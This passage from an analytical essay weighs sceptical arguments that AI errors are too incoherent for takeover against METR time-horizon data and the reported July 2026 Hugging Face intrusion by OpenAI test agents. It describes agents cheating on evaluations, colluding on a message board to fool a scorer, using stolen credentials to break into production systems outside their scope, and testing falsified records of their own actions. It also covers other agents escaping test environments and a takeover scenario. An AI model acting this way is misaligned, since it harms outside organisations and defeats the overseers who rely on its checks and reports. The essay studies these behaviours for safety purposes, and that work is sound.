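Critics also attacked the claim that few processes of this kind act as optimizers. They argued that very few produce grammatical English either, yet language models do because developers train them to. One of the paper's authors accepted the comparison and said it illustrated the paper's point that developers have to work for every useful property. Critics pointed out that AI companies spend enormous effort on making models finish long and difficult jobs. The author replied that this effort reduces total error and does not particularly favour consistent errors over scattered ones. Even if that is right, a model that rarely errs can carry out a long plan however its few errors are distributed.

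### What the authors changed

An author replied to the LessWrong post soon after it appeared and agreed with some of its points. The author wrote that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The term had at least two other meanings that the team had not studied, namely how few errors a model makes and whether its errors within a single run are related. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

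In a later reply, an author apologised that the team had written the blog post much more hastily than the paper, but maintained that the critic was wrong about the paper. The author described the relationship between model size and incoherence as complex, and claimed only that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors more coherent.

The changes in wording are small but useful. In its abstract for the ICLR machine-learning conference, *The Hot Mess of AI* stated that models become more incoherent the longer they reason and act. The revised abstract states that their failures become more incoherent, and calls the measure "error-incoherence". The blog post used to conclude that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence" and now concludes that it doesn't imply more coherent errors. The post also now calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures, instead of simply evidence.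 The revised abstract still singles out the settings in which larger models were more incoherent and predicts industrial accidents.

No independent team appears to have published a replication. Repeating the experiments on models from late 2026 would be especially valuable, because those models work for far longer than the ones originally tested.

### Models that finish longer tasks

Several critics thought the idea conflicted with the steady growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete. The usual evidence for this growth comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times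 on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length.

The horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, which are closely related to what sceptics think AI lacks. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons with more tasks and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

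That is about as far as the method can currently measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody knows how far beyond that the best models have gone. In June METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, emphasizing long and difficult work, and did not try to assess its alignment. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI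 research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

This is compatible with the result about longer reasoning, because METR counts how often models succeed, while error incoherence describes the failures that remain. Success rates and incoherence can both rise if models fail less often on tasks of a given length but their remaining failures vary more from run to run.

However, the success rate matters more for the sceptics' argument about takeover. A plan with ten steps has a 99% chance of working if each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, even if every failure is random. Carlsmith's requirement is that an AI's later behaviour be consistent enough to carry out its plan. This depends on how much the AI errs over the whole plan, and an AI can still meet the requirement if variance makes up a large share of its error.

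A model with a long horizon can still fail often. Suppose that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task and cannot recover. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, it completes five-hour tasks about 80% of the time, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. It would complete a 500-hour project about four times in ten billion attempts. This estimate is far too pessimistic for an agent that can notice mistakes and try again, but it shows why today's horizons alone don't imply that a months-long campaign would be easy.

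The sceptics may not be reassured for long, though. The 50% horizon would have to double about five times to reach 500 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January update, estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, five doublings would take about a year and a half, though the post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

The benchmark may also not reflect ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that real research tasks are messier and that models complete much shorter ones than the charts suggest. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks that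 a computer can mark as right or wrong. The hot mess experiments have the same limit, because calculating bias requires a definite correct answer. Neither body of evidence is a good guide to how a model behaves when its goal is open-ended and people are working against it.

METR's tasks also give the agent a goal. Working for 16 hours on an assigned problem shows that an agent can pursue a goal it was given, but not that it has one of its own. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, places current cases of misbehaviour somewhere between unintended harm and persistent harmful goals. It says it is unproven whether models can develop stable objectives that make undermining human control a lasting aim.

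An assigned goal can be enough to make misbehaviour persistent. Sol cheated to get a good score, and hiding code in one submission to learn about secret tests makes sense only as preparation for a later submission. This behaviour is closer to the reward hacking that Hägele and colleagues warned about than to their example of a distracted plant operator. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued an aim over many more steps.

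## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: harm from sustained pursuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The intrusion took several days and thousands of steps. Investigators could read much of what the agents wrote before acting, whereas after the PocketOS deletion, which took one request, nobody could tell what the agent had believed about the volume it deleted.

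Two accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on the break-in and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by an outside team (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines how the agents behaved and why, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the messages the agents exchanged. Greenblatt's complaint in April about careless AI systems had led a commenter to ask how a "conspiracy of lazy minions" could succeed.

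### A test that many agents could not pass

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. OpenAI switches off some safeguards for such tests to measure a model's full ability. It intended the agents to work without access to the internet or to each other. Starting on 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of them, many with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

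Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An agent that had tried everything the rules allowed and still had days of budget left tended to look for another way to pass.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents in a shared internal software store and left a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

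### From a message board to a break-in

Within hours of that message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got its answer improperly, so they set out to fool the scorer. On 9 July an agent with a much larger budget took over from the agent that had started the message board and began assigning jobs to others.

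The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent read files on a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. By that afternoon they could run commands on Hugging Face's machines. Less than 13 hours after first running code there, they had administrative access across several groups of servers. About 700 agents took part in all.

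*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average.

The agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took some private data and many credentials. They also misused an account at another service and someone else's rented computing environment. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The harm went a little beyond the first level of the severity scale because it involved several organisations, but it did not come close to disrupting a whole sector.

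The intrusion could have done more harm if agents had altered a popular public model, because the change might have reached many other organisations, as CrowdStrike's file did. One agent found that it could restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It wrote that it should hold back because of the ethical risk, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that it restarted or deleted any. But a company can't count on an intruder to show such restraint, and this agent still went on using the stolen credentials.

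### How it ended, and who should have stopped it

The attack was at its height when, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, suddenly stopped running. No defender had stopped them. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs but don't know what it was. Hugging Face, whose AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion, shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It did not know whose agents they were, so it reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July.

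OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when an alert led its staff to agents breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The next day it connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack and began shutting down the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model.

Much of the argument about responsibility concerns what OpenAI could have noticed earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several signals that the company missed or did not act on. Agents had been leaving each other messages in the software store since May, and on 26 May an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software store offline. OpenAI repaired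 it, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents off course, but these elements were not rare individually. OpenAI's review found that the research model had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems it was supposed to leave alone, and that it did so more often as training went on.

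The company points out that its commercial products have protections that these tests lacked. In early experiments, the instructions and software it uses in those products cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and each of the main breakthroughs at Hugging Face began with one agent whose discovery the others could copy.

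Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the incident was still likely to raise questions about liability and what companies must disclose. Others questioned the outside investigation because OpenAI had agreed its scope and could remove non-public information from the published version. One critic wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as officials who investigate plane crashes. Wijk and colleagues took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and wrote that, except where they said so, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

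### What the agents were after

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, and Fortune (2026) had given much the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other attempts. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the sorting carefully and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. They also found it too ready to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading. The order of events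 is better evidence for their view. The agents knew how to produce the answers before they attacked Hugging Face, so most had little reason to steal any.

The difference matters because an agent that wants an answer can stop when it has one, whereas a motive to deceive whatever checks its work could carry over to other tasks. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts were interested in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful tests of this. The agents' stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people.

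OpenAI was not having a model read the transcripts, so the check the agents were guarding against did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had already worked out. Like the PocketOS deletion, the break-in probably came from a false belief about an ordinary task, but this time the belief sustained days of work by hundreds of agents.

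### A narrow aim, pursued for days

As a group, the agents clearly engaged in sustained goal pursuit. An agent running out of budget might pass its notes to another agent or volunteer for an experiment that would probably ruin its own score but teach the others something. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

The individual agents were often disorganized. One sent out a proposal and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help, hoping only to find something interesting.

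A group can tolerate a lot of individual failure if it shares its successes. In the earlier ten-step example, a system with a 1% chance at each step would almost never complete all ten. If 700 agents attempt each step independently and share the first success, the chance that at least one succeeds at a given step is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and the chance of completing all ten steps is about 99%. Real copies of one model don't fail independently, so the true figure would be lower. But the variation between runs that Hägele and colleagues measured helps the group, which needs only one good run at each step. The agents also have to recognise a useful result and build on it, which they do because they share an aim, whereas agents making random errors would not.

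The agents were much less varied in their judgement. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task. One noted this, added that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and carried on. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part. They found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model and could see what the others were doing, so 700 separate decisions provided very little independent checking.

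Neither account suggests that the agents planned to gain control over people. OpenAI wrote in a summary that their actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", but the agents were still trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious. The agents rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because one of them considered it social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access.

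This is less reassuring than it may appear, because the investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their narrow aim also led them to collect access that could serve many other aims. Of the 100 agents in the sorted sample, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. On 13 July, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store. Six days later, agents running a different research model found material that the earlier ones had left behind and used it to regain that access. Carlsmith's account of power-seeking requires an AI to care about outcomes over a long enough period to gain power and use it. Here the access outlasted the agents that first obtained it, so a later system could start where they had stopped.

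### What is left of the sceptical argument

The intrusion fits the sceptics' premise that far-reaching control takes many steps. Gaining administrative access to Hugging Face's servers took thousands of actions rather than a single error by one agent, and those actions fitted together because the agents were all pursuing the same goal. The incident is therefore consistent with the claim that an incoherent failure will not amount to a takeover.

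Some sceptics were reassured by the idea that AI systems were too careless to keep a plan going, but that reassurance is now much harder to justify. METR's time horizons had already suggested that one agent could work for many hours on an assigned problem, and in July a large group of agents kept up an unauthorised project for days. Long plans may also be easier for groups than for individuals, if agents can hand over their work to one another.

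Sceptics can still reasonably reply that the agents, as of 13 July, had not found the general way to fool the scorer that they were looking for. Their activity was very conspicuous, and Hugging Face detected them within days. People began to resist only near the end, while a takeover would have to survive determined resistance for much longer.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, thought the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full takeover. The investigator argued that a future group of agents could secretly establish itself inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to find it and recruit newer models as the company built them. By the time the company and perhaps governments depended on those models, removing them might be impossible. A reader suggested a simpler interpretation, that the agents were trying very hard to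 finish a task and that communicating and hiding information happened to help. The two views are compatible, since an agent that only wants to finish its task could still have a reason to stop people from interrupting it. But nobody has defined a scale for measuring "halfway", and the July agents made little effort to hide from people, while the secret group would have to hide well for a long time.

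### Shorter episodes of the same summer

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models had reached the internet from a test environment and broken into the production systems of three organisations. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

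The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has also published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing. Wijk and colleagues cite the report when they mention that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too. This suggests that some of the behaviour was more than isolated slips.

The Anthropic incidents all involved several steps, but the models reacted differently to evidence that something was wrong. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address resembled the name of the fictional target in its test. It realised that it was working in a real environment but carried on because it believed the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased model had reportedly scanned 9,000 targets, according to the AI Incident Database, but it stopped when it realised that it had broken into a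 real company. The agents at Hugging Face knew they were out of scope, and most continued anyway.

In the third incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library for the programming language Python, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the library's automatic defences removed it. This was the closest thing to a single harmful act, because publishing the package was one action and other people's computers then ran it, as they had run CrowdStrike's file. But one of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that routinely installs and scans new packages. The model took credentials there and used them to enter the company's infrastructure, and that part of the harm depended on the model continuing to pursue its task.
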